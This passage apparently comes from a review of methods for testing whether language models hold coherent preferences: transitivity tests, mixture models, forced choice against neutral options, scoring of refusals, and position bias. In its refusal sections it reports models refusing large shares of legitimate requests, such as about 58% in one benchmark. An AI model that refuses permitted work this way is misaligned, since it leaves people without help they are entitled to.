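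A third condition, the mixture model, requires that the probabilities could come from a chooser who draws a complete ranking at random for each question and follows it. Such probabilities must satisfy P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1 for every three options, and for up to five options these inequalities are also sufficient. The table gives the lowest P(A,C) that each condition permits for an indecisive model and for a decisive one.

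| Condition | P(A,B) = 0.70, P(B,C) = 0.60 | P(A,B) = 0.99, P(B,C) = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of rankings | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Weak transitivity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strong transitivity | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The mixture condition is the most lenient of the three for the indecisive model and nearly the strictest for the decisive one. A model that answers 50-50 on everything satisfies all three conditions. Noise therefore raises a model's cycle rate but can help it satisfy these conditions.

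Most significance tests assume weak transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small or noisy sample will usually pass, and a model that answers at random would pass most of them. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes a violation as the null hypothesis, so passing requires evidence of transitivity. If the data rank three options A, B, C, the test statistic is the smaller of the evidence that A beats C and the combined evidence that A beats B and B beats C. It must exceed 4.23 at the 5% level. With 20 replies per pair, choosing A over C 14 times gives 3.3 for the first quantity, which is too low, while 15 times gives 5.2. Every triple has to pass, and a model that answers at random would rarely do so. The threshold comes from large-sample theory, so it is only approximate for 20 replies, but it illustrates how much data a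 finding of transitivity needs.

### Tests on gambles and moral principles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested weak transitivity and the mixture model on ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were tuned for chat or instructions. The models chose between gambles from experiments on people, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing the odds and prizes, two option orders and ten random seeds gave 60,000 single-token answers in total. Combining the two orders left 20 replies per pair in each format.

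Bayes factors measured how well each transitivity condition predicted the data relative to an unrestricted model. Only 11 of the 600 factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from tuned models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

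Indecision could explain why base models appear more rational than tuned ones. The Bayes factor here is the share of plausible choice probabilities that satisfy the condition after seeing the data, divided by the share that satisfied it beforehand. Song and colleagues put the prior share at 5% for the mixture model with five options, so the factor can't exceed 20. A language model that splits ten to ten on every pair, whether from random choice or position lock, would come close to that maximum, because probabilities near one half comfortably satisfy the mixture condition. Its factor for weak transitivity would be near 1, which is inconclusive. Song and colleagues found that the base models' choices consistently favoured the mixture model, as those of indecisive models would, and that Llama 3 70B Instruct was the only model whose choices didn't generally favour it. The experiment is good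 evidence that strong violations are rare on these gambles, but much weaker evidence that the models have rankings.

A later study from the same research group, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), removes sampling noise by reading the token probabilities directly. The researchers asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. The researchers took the situations from a standard collection and grouped them by severity into six blocks, each containing all 21 pairs of principles. They ran every block in both presentation orders, with reasoning off, and rescaled the probabilities of the tokens "1"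 and "2" to sum to one.

This gave 12 sets of choices per model. Besides testing weak transitivity and the mixture model, the researchers applied a stricter test, which requires the model to follow a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every choice.

| Model | Weak transitivity | Single ranking at 0.9 | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
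| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Only 0.24% of all possible choice patterns over seven options are rankings, so 36 passes in 60 is far more than random answers would produce. But many of the passes don't reflect the content of the situations. Llama 4, Gemini and Grok had five blocks in total that passed in both presentation orders, and in all five the second ranking reversed between 17 and 20 of the 21 pairs. In Gemini's fifth block, for example, physical care went from the worst violation to the mildest, and loyalty went from the mildest to the worst. A strong preference for one position would cause these reversals if the researchers listed the principles in a fixed sequence when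 they made the pairs. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were much more stable, so their passes are better evidence of a ranking.

A model can fail the mixture test even if its ranking is clear. At least three sets passed the 0.9 test but failed this one. If a model chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.999, and A over C with probability 0.95, it fails the mixture condition because 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.95 is more than 1. Few people would call this model incoherent, since it clearly ranks A above B and B above C, and is only slightly less certain about A over C.

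When Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact because the hierarchy was mostly absent from the separate sets.

For the mixture test they are clearly right. Averaging pulls probabilities towards one half, where the condition is easy to meet, and the average of sets that pass will always pass. The ranking itself is harder to dismiss. Averaging the two presentation orders cancels position preferences, so it may reveal a weak response to content that position had hidden. Averaging also can't explain why four models from different developers agree on the order. A more likely explanation is that the models respond to severity, since human raters judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty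 one in every block. The claim that the pooled rankings match none of the separate sets is also not quite correct, because Wasson and colleagues list the pooled GPT-5.2 ranking for both orders of its fourth block. Testing each block after averaging only the two orders would help separate the effect of removing position preferences from the effect of blending different situations.

### One noisy ordering or several

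Pooling can also create cycles. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but in the pooled data the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with the three rankings as the voters.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that many inconsistencies in language models arise in this way. They tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks of 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment.

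Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task under four prompts and in both orders, with random letters as labels. Two prompts gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. The researchers used each model's default temperature, forced a choice, and discarded replies that named neither label.

They first asked whether a single ranking with noise could explain the choices. They measured the average shortfall from strong transitivity. If P(A,B) is 0.8 and P(B,C) is 0.6, strong transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least 0.8, so a P(A,C) of 0.7 is a shortfall of 0.1. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so they needed a baseline. To get one, they scored each item by its average win rate, fitted a curve that turns differences in score into choice probabilities, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The curve can take any shape, as long as a larger difference never lowers the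 probability.

The real shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones in nearly every pooled dataset. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. To rule out effects of prompt and order, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of the two, and the excess remained significant in all eight.

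They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. A Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score θ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function σ. In the mixture, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i,j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ],

where πₖ is the weight of the kth component and αₖ is the chance that this component flips a coin instead of using its scores. They allowed up to five components and summarised the weights as an effective count, which is 1 if one component does all the work and 5 if five share it equally. Each cell below gives this count, followed by the median excess shortfall in the controlled tests.

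| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 / 0.078 | 4.08 / 0.021 | 1.64* / 0.024 | 2.99 / 0.017 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 / 0.026 | 1.99 / 0.019 | 2.00 / 0.012 | 2.18 / 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 / 0.086 | 1.00 / 0.041 | 1.00 / 0.028 | 1.00 / 0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 / 0.033 | 1.00 / 0.031 | 3.12 / 0.011 | 1.00 / 0.011 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 / 0.092 | 1.00 / 0.077 | 3.49* / 0.058 | 4.86 / 0.063 |
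| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* / 0.039 | 4.48 / 0.055 | 1.88 / 0.038 | 3.03 / 0.030 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 / 0.086 | 2.97* / not listed | 1.00 / 0.017 | 1.11 / 0.0002 |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly.

When the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

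#### What unequal noise can explain

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices. Their test supports a narrower claim, because strong transitivity follows from a single ordering only if the noise is the same for every item. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets each outcome have its own variance. Suppose three options have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The choice probabilities are

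- first over second: Φ(1/√0.02) ≈ 1.00
- second over third: Φ(1/√25.01) ≈ 0.58
- first over third: Φ(2/√25.01) ≈ 0.66.

Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be about 1.00, so it falls short by 0.34. This happens even though there is only one ordering, because the model evaluates the third option very erratically, which limits how reliably any other option can beat it.

The city task may contain a real case. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its dominant component. Triples that include Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion rather than a difference in values, which seems right because city populations have a correct order. A single ranking with a very wide spread for Denver might describe this pattern about as well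 as several rankings. Chawla and colleagues didn't fit a model with item-specific noise, so the improvement in prediction doesn't favour several rankings over this alternative.

The table gives further reason for doubt, because strong transitivity failed even in the eight of 28 combinations of model and task where the fit used essentially one component. One of these, OLMo on half-lives, has a component count of 1.00 and one of the largest excesses, so multiple orderings can't be the explanation there. The paper attributes the small gains on jokes and cities to nearly single-component fits, but by its own counts, the fits used several components for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities.

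The controls for order and labels are also incomplete. Fixing the presentation order keeps a position preference constant but doesn't remove it, and a constant preference can itself violate strong transitivity. Suppose A scores 0.8 more than B, B scores 0.8 more than C, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. If A comes before B, and C comes before both, the logistic function gives 0.79 for A over B, 0.57 for B over C and 0.75 for A over C. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 0.79. Pooling the two orders cancels such a bonus, but the researchers' pooled test also mixes the four prompts. A test that fixed the prompt and averaged the orders would address both problems.

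The researchers randomised the letters used as labels but did not test their effect separately. Their pseudocode draws two letters for each pair and reuses them for every prompt, order and sample. If the experiment worked this way, a model that tends to choose some letters over others would show a persistent bias on each pair within a fixed order, and more samples would not average it out.

One score per item with equal noise still describes these choices poorly, which matters for anyone who ranks outcomes with a standard Bradley–Terry model. Genuine majority cycles, like the one with the athlete, are stronger evidence than shortfalls from strong transitivity. In a Thurstonian model with independent normal noise, the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so unequal variances can't produce such a cycle. The controlled results cover strong transitivity and a related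 measure based on Bradley–Terry, but not weak transitivity, so it is unclear how common these cycles are once prompt and order are fixed.

The moral-principles experiment also limits the mixture explanation. A Bradley–Terry component and a coin flip each amount to a probability distribution over rankings, so any combination of them must satisfy the mixture condition, which 47 of the 60 sets in that experiment failed. Those sets couldn't have come from exactly the kind of process that Chawla and colleagues describe, however many components it had. Some of the failures were probably slight, and the two papers tested different models on different questions, but together their results make it hard to treat several hidden rankings as a general explanation of inconsistency.

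### Pooling across contexts

The components in a mixture are hidden, but sometimes the researcher knows that different orderings come from the model working in different settings. For example, an assistant might be able to answer at once (A), ask a clarifying question (B) or refer the user to a specialist (C). In a general chat application, it chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.6 and A over C with probability 0.9. On a medical helpline, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0. The settings are invented, but the numbers come from an example by Wasson and colleagues. The assistant has a clear ranking in each setting, which is A, B, C in the chat application and B, C, A on the helpline.

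With equal numbers of questions from both settings, the pooled probabilities are 0.55 for A over B, 0.75 for B over C and 0.45 for A over C. These form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Pooling also makes the assistant look indecisive. Its average confidence is 0.80 in the chat application and 0.90 on the helpline, but 0.62 in the pooled data.

A single utility function can't reproduce the cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled data gives the order B, A, C, which the assistant follows in neither setting. The model predicts that the assistant will choose A over C 57% of the time, but the actual rates are 90% in one setting and 0% in the other.

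The result also depends on how many questions come from each setting. If four fifths come from the chat application, the pooled probabilities become 0.76, 0.66 and 0.72. The cycle disappears and the fitted order is A, B, C, although the assistant's behaviour in each setting hasn't changed. Testing on held-out questions may not reveal the problem, because they normally have the same mix of settings as the fitting questions.

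Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations when they placed questions after software engineering extracts, which suggests that irrelevant text has little effect. A medical helpline setting, however, changes what the assistant ought to do. Pooling answers across such settings could also distort comparisons between model sizes. In the survey by Sauter and Schirmer, the largest models changed their answers more than the smallest when a dilemma became emotional or involved the reader's family. If larger models generally adapt more to their setting, pooling will lower their measured coherence more, even if they are perfectly consistent within each setting. Fitting a separate utility function for each setting and then comparing them would avoid this bias.

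## Experiments that change the allowed answers: forced choice, neutral options and refusals

The list of allowed answers limits what a model can answer before any answers are pooled. If a prompt offers only A and B, a model that is indifferent, lacks information or objects to the comparison still has to pick a letter, and the researcher records that letter as a preference.

Removing the neutral option raises some scores and lowers others. Suppose a model clearly prefers one outcome in 60 of 100 pairs and would call the other 40 pairs equal. With a neutral option, it states a preference on 60% of pairs and gives the same answer when a question is repeated, so its repeat agreement is 100%. Without the neutral option, it must choose an outcome in the 40 equal pairs too, and at a temperature of 1 it may pick either with equal probability. Its preferences then look complete because it states one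 on every pair, but its repeated answers match on only about 20 of the 40 equal pairs. Repeat agreement falls to about 80%, and greedy decoding would hide even this sign of indifference.

Completeness allows indifference, so a model that answers "equal" can still have complete preferences, but a model that answers "it depends" or objects to the comparison may not. Forced choice hides this difference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly argues that forced comparisons give the choices people make under conflict or indifference the same authority as their firm judgements.

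### The Political Compass criticism

The criticism of forced choice in this field goes back largely to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose from four options, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral answer. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues objected that if a model takes sides only when forced, the side it picks doesn't justify conclusions about the model.

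They gave the propositions and options to ten models at a temperature of zero, without any instruction to choose. Two versions of Mistral 7B picked an option on 76% and 71% of the propositions, the highest rates in the group. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 picked one on 45%, and the 7-billion-parameter version on 6.5%. The newer version of GPT-3.5 picked an option once, and neither version of GPT-4 ever did. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Only 6 were refusals to answer. In another 22 the model argued for one side, so the scoring may have discarded some real leanings along with the neutral replies.

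Next, they added one of four instructions, which ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the researcher would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while GPT-3.5 gave at least 81%. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with those that mentioned bad consequences. The choice of forcing prompt therefore affects which models produce usable data, and so which models can be compared.

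The researchers also reworded the opening question in ten ways while keeping a forcing prompt in place. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. Without forcing, GPT-3.5 had answered only one proposition, while Mistral had answered about three quarters of them. One would expect this pattern if forcing produces answers that reflect little underlying opinion, but two models are too few to establish that.

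### Removing the middle option

Removing one answer option can change the result of an evaluation. In a pilot that Andric (2025) describes in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, each scenario offered a selfish, a balanced and an altruistic choice. Every model chose "Balanced" every time, which most measures of consistency would score as perfect. To tell the models apart, Andric removed the middle option and gave 24 models 17 scenarios with two options each, such as whether a friend should keep all of $100 or donate all of it. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average, with a range from 48% to 85%.

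Andric concludes that forced choice reveals preferences that hedging had hidden. The average partly supports this, since models with no leaning would have scored near 50%. The spread between models is weaker evidence. Each model answered 51 times, and if all 24 had the same 65.6% chance of choosing the altruistic option on every trial, their scores would still have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, compared with the observed 8.8. Some scenarios also treat balance as altruism. One offers a choice between keeping $10 and splitting it evenly, so a model that would always choose an even split looks generous there but has no way to express that preference for the $100.

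The same problem affects Andric's main finding, that models overstate their altruism. He compared their self-ratings of 77.5%, given on a seven-point scale with a midpoint, with binary choices that had no neutral option. A model that always favours balance could rate itself as fairly altruistic, then choose at random in each forced scenario and score 50%. It would appear to overstate its altruism by a wide margin without contradicting itself.

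Changing the number of options can also create apparent contradictions when no option is neutral. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, wrote 1,079 moral dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one per moral foundation (such as care, loyalty and sanctity). They asked models whether they would take a single action, and had them choose among two, three or all six. GPT-4o rarely chose the sanctity action from a longer list but agreed with it comparatively often when it appeared alone. Llama 3 70B often chose the authority action from the list but rejected it when it appeared alone.

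Neither pattern has to be an inconsistency, though Jotautaitė and colleagues count both as one. Someone can approve of an action but prefer five others, or find all six wrong and still name the least bad, because the single question is about whether an action is acceptable and the longer list is about how it ranks. A model would contradict itself if, for instance, it picked authority over care from the list, then rejected authority and accepted care when judging each alone. GPT-4o ranked as the most consistent model in the study and Llama 3 70B as the least, but GPT-4o also wrote and graded the dilemmas, which may have helped it.

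### Three answer rules for stated and revealed preferences

The broadest experiment on neutral options is *Mind the Gap*, which measures how well the values a model endorses in the abstract (its stated preferences) match its choices in concrete dilemmas (its revealed preferences). To test stated preferences, the researchers paired 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and asked the model which value in each pair should take priority when they conflict. To test revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each action stands for certain values. In the forced version of each test, the model had to pick a side. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two sides were equal, or that the choice depends or is undecidable for it. The researchers ranked the 16 values separately for each test and computed the rank correlation between the two lists.

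Neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of replies on the abstract questions, and rates on the dilemmas varied more by model family. The Llama models mostly kept choosing sides, while the 8-billion-parameter Mistral models were neutral in nearly all cases. Some of this neutrality may come from the answer options, because two of the four are neutral. A model that picked letters at random would be neutral half the time, close to the lowest rate on the abstract questions. A rate of 50% therefore isn't clear evidence of indifference, though random picking can't explain rates near 100%.

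The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings because including them would produce too many ties. How much data this removes depends on how often the model is neutral. The abstract test has 240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings, or 1,200 questions, so each value appears in 150 of them. A model that is neutral 48% of the time leaves about 78 usable answers per value, and one that is neutral 95% of the time leaves between 7 and 8. Each model's ranking looks complete, but the second is based on about a tenth as much data. The researchers did exclude models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

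The answer rule affected both the correlations and their relation to capability. The study measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Stated test | Revealed test | Correlation between the two rankings | Its rank correlation with capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
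| Neutral allowed | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 comes entirely from the procedure, since its choices in the dilemmas were the same in both cases. The researchers attribute the rise to the neutral options filtering out weak preferences, so that the ranking rests on comparisons where the model has a firm view. That is plausible, but it also means the 0.7 applies only to questions where the model chose a side when it could have stayed neutral.

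The drop in the third row should be interpreted differently, because the method discards neutral answers even when they match. If a model answers "it depends" to both the abstract question and the concrete dilemma, its answers are consistent, but the method drops both and computes a correlation from whatever remains. A value near zero then shows mostly that little data remained, and is poor evidence that the model's choices in concrete dilemmas contradict its abstract answers.

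Under one of the three rules, more capable models appear to act more in line with their stated values. The other two rules show no trend, so a study that used only one rule would have reached a conclusion that depended on its choice of rule. The positive result is also fragile. With 16 models, the correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.42 and not significant, and correcting for three tests would raise the p-value to about 0.06. Capable models may also be better at using a four-option menu, and so choose letters arbitrarily less often when they give non-neutral answers.

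The researchers then tried to raise the correlation by placing each model's own stated ranking in its instructions and telling it to favour the higher value in every conflict. This did not reliably work, and it lowered the correlation in the Claude models. The models may have ignored the instruction. The dilemmas may also be unable to recover a ranking even from a model that follows one, since an action often represents several values at once. In that case, every correlation in the table has a ceiling well below 1, and a low correlation is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

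### Does an even split record indifference?

Defenders of forced choice usually argue that it loses nothing important. Behavioural economists routinely make people choose between two options and expect some of those people to be indifferent. Random utility models, which include the Thurstonian model, were built for such data and give two outcomes equal utilities when the answers split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues treat position lock the same way.

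The defence works for indifference, as long as the model breaks ties evenly, but it works less well for objections. Suppose a model always prefers saving 12 people to saving 8 in the same country, but refuses on principle to rank countries, so it picks at random when the options name different ones. It chooses 12 over 8 every time within country X and within country Y, but only half the time when the choice is between 12 in X and 8 in Y, or 12 in Y and 8 in X. A Thurstonian fit that treats the countries alike has to give all four comparisons the same probability, and the best compromise, 75%, is wrong by 25 points on each. If the model were indifferent between the countries, it would save 12 rather than 8 in all four cases, and the fit would be excellent. So an even split can mean that two outcomes are worth the same or that the model won't compare them, and a single utility scale can represent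 only the first.

Whether models break ties evenly is an empirical question, and Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, come close to answering it by specifying the indifference themselves. Their prompts describe a user who either likes or avoids risk and who is indifferent between, for example, vivid and muted colours. In separate runs, they asked the model one of three things:

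- to report the user's colour preference, with "indifferent" and "not stated" among the answers
- to choose between two products for the user, such as a tangerine and a pewter phone case
- to make the same choice with "indifferent" and "not enough information" as extra options.

The experiment measured how far the answer probabilities moved when only the user's attitude to risk changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). The user has no colour preference in either case, so the shift should be 0. The table covers 20 questions per model.

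| Model | Probability of a correct report | Shift, forced choice | Shift, neutral options allowed | Probability of "indifferent" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.000 | 0.368 | under 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.257 | 0.858 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.946 | 0.834 | 0.561 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.205 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.989 | 0.599 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
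| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.892 | 0.526 | 0.287 | 0.768 |

Qwen3 reported the user's indifference between colours almost perfectly, but its colour choice reversed almost completely when the user's attitude to risk changed. The probability of choosing a given colour shifted by 0.967, so the model must have been nearly certain in both conditions. Fitting a utility model to either set of choices would produce a strong colour preference for a user who has none. Adding a tie-breaking rule to the prompt, that the user takes whichever option comes first, helped only partly, as Qwen3 and Mistral followed it with probability between 0.62 and 0.83.

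Neutral options reduced the shift in most models but not in Gemma, which seldom chose them. They also made OLMo less responsive to the user's attitude to risk on separate questions where that attitude should have decided the answer. The effect of that attitude on OLMo's choices fell to 13% of its usual size, probably because the model had begun to answer "indifferent" there too. Ren and colleagues caution that the two shift columns cover different sets of answers and are not strictly comparable.

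These results concern a fictional user's indifference, not the model's own. The effect was also smaller for other attributes, with forced-choice shifts ranging from under 0.001 to 0.338 for patience and a preference about sound. Still, the results undermine the assumption that an indifferent chooser will split evenly, because a forced choice can make a nearby association look like a firm, repeatable preference.

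Other evidence is more favourable to forced choice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias and found that it rarely moved the measured balance between groups by more than 5 percentage points. Models did use the option, but when they chose an answer, their preferences closely resembled those under forced choice. This is more reassuring about averages than about consistency. If a model favours one group in 55 of 100 forced answers, and a neutral option removes 11 of those answers and 9 of the others, the share stays at 55% (44 of 80), whether the 20 removed answers were firm or arbitrary.

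Neutral options can also hide real preferences. A model trained to avoid taking sides may answer "it depends" by default, much as survey respondents use "don't know" to save effort. The above-chance altruism in Andric's redesigned test suggests that at least some of the "Balanced" answers hid a leaning. A direct test would force a choice on the pairs that a model calls neutral and check whether the answers survive rewording and a change of option order. Stable answers would mean that the neutral option had hidden a preference, and unstable ones that the apparent preference came from the forced choice.

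Many researchers keep forced choice for practical reasons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Political Compass Test because the test gives a consistent basis for comparing many models. It limits its conclusions to positions on that test. *GYROval* keeps two options per scenario, although it cites an earlier spot check in which five of six of GPT-4's free-text replies were balanced. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. Forced choice is easier to justify there because doing neither task isn't an option in the situation itself.

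### Four ways to count a refusal

A refusal is in effect a neutral answer that the researchers didn't offer, and they have to decide how to score it. Suppose they ask 100 questions twice, 50 easy and 50 contested, each with two options. A small model answers the easy questions the same way both times and the contested ones at random, so it gives the same answer twice on 75 questions on average. A large model also answers the easy questions consistently but refuses all the contested ones. Another large model does the same on the easy questions, but refuses each contested question half the time and otherwise answers at random.

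| Rule | Small model | Large model, always refuses contested items | Large model, refuses them half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop items with a refusal | 75% | 100% | 90% |
| Two refusals count as a match | 75% | 100% | 69% |
| Any refusal counts as a failure | 75% | 50% | 56% |
| Replace refusals with coin flips | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The model that always refuses scores 25 points higher on consistency than the small one under the first two rules, 25 points lower under the third, and the same under the fourth, although its behaviour is the same in all four rows. Counting two refusals as a match favours models that refuse every time over those that refuse intermittently. This is reasonable when testing whether a model behaves predictably, but less so when testing whether it has stable preferences, because two refusals give no evidence of what it prefers.

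If a model refuses a share r of the items both times and answers consistently on a share a of the rest, its score is (1 − r)a when refusals count as failures and (1 − r)a + r when they count as matches. These scores differ by r, and the other two rules give scores between them, so r limits how much the choice of rule can affect any published score. If a model refuses 1% of items both times, the choice changes its score by at most one percentage point. If it refuses 30%, the choice can change the score by more than most differences between models.

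Dropping refusals tends to favour models that refuse more, because models usually refuse the questions on which they would otherwise be least consistent. A fairer comparison uses only the items that every compared model answered. In the example, those are the 50 easy items, on which all three models score 100%, so the apparent difference disappears. The remaining items may be unusually easy, though, so evaluations need to report the share of items answered alongside the score.

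### What published studies do

Studies differ in how they treat refusals and unparseable replies, and few compare the rules. Scherrer and colleagues use a default of 0.5, which is equivalent to a guess. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests whether models' confidence is well calibrated, does the same with four options per question by scoring every unparseable reply as 25% confidence. It groups policy refusals, admissions of uncertainty and free-text answers without a letter into one category, even though a free-text answer may state a clear choice. *GYROval* excludes refusals from its count of replies per scenario.

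*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) removes refusals from most of its tasks but counts them as correct answers in the disinformation task, where declining is arguably the right response. It identifies refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". This search would also flag a reply like "As an AI I have no stake in this, but I would choose B", which does choose an option.

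*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports refusals separately instead of including them in a score. Of its six models, only Llama 3.1 8B refused repeatedly. It did so for 107 of the 627 fictional people it had to play, and more often for very religious people and those aged 15 to 18. Dropping these cases without comment would have changed the make-up of the sample as well as its size, and this reason for reporting refusals separately applies widely.

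Hedging makes the refusal count even less certain. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models biology research prompts and found a refusal rate of 30.2% when it counted direct and indirect refusals. Adding prompts that received no response raised the rate to 31.5%, and adding partial compliance raised it to 47.3%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses another language model to grade replies from 0 for a refusal to 100 for a direct answer, with heavy hedging at 50. A researcher who needs a yes-or-no count must then decide whether a 50 is a refusal. A study that records only the token probabilities of A and B misses refusals, partial compliance and hedging altogether.

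### Refusals and model size

The available evidence doesn't show refusals rising or falling steadily with model size. If they did, each counting rule would bias scaling trends in a predictable direction. In the Political Compass experiment, the middle-sized of three Llama 2 models picked an option most often. In the study of warmth training, the original Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters refused similar numbers of medical questions (708 and 633). The smaller model refused more trivia questions (45 against 18) but fewer questions about common misconceptions (129 against 184).

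Later training had a much larger effect, even though the model's size stayed the same. After researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter model to sound warmer, its refusals on the medical questions fell from 633 to 50. A version trained to sound colder refused 710 of them.

Comparisons across developers do not isolate the effect of model size. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which analyses how models decline requests, Llama 3.1 8B complied 8% of the time and Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode 38%, but the models differ in developer, generation and mode as well as size. *HealMed* (2026) found refusal rates below 0.5% for four proprietary models on open medical questions. GPT-4o had the highest rate, mostly because of questions in Swahili and Zulu, and the researchers warn that such differences may reflect company policy rather than capability.

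Newer models don't always refuse less. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts written as legitimate requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones. At rates like these, the rule for counting refusals could move a consistency score by tens of points. Which model gains depends on the topic of the questions and on who trained the model.

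## Experiments that swap the order and labels of the options

A model that answers every forced choice with a valid letter may still be responding to the letter rather than the option it labels. The usual remedy is counterbalancing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner applied it to survey answers in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), randomising the order of the options so that each one appeared under different letters. According to Won and colleagues, the models' answers then became much more evenly spread, which suggests that position bias had caused much of the apparent difference between models.

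*GYROval* treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy for the bias when a company's service returns only text. Telling a model that the order is random, or asking it to reason first, doesn't remove the bias. An even spread of answers after reordering may mean that the models have no strong views, or that they keep giving the same letter whichever option it labels.

### How a fixed letter becomes an even split

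Claude Opus 4.8 always answered "B" on the dilemma between fairness and the greatest total benefit. Fairness was option B in half of the 40 draws, so Opus chose it 20 times and had a counterbalanced score of 0.50. A model that weighed the two options and found them equally good could also score 0.50. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places and chose fairness in 93% of draws.

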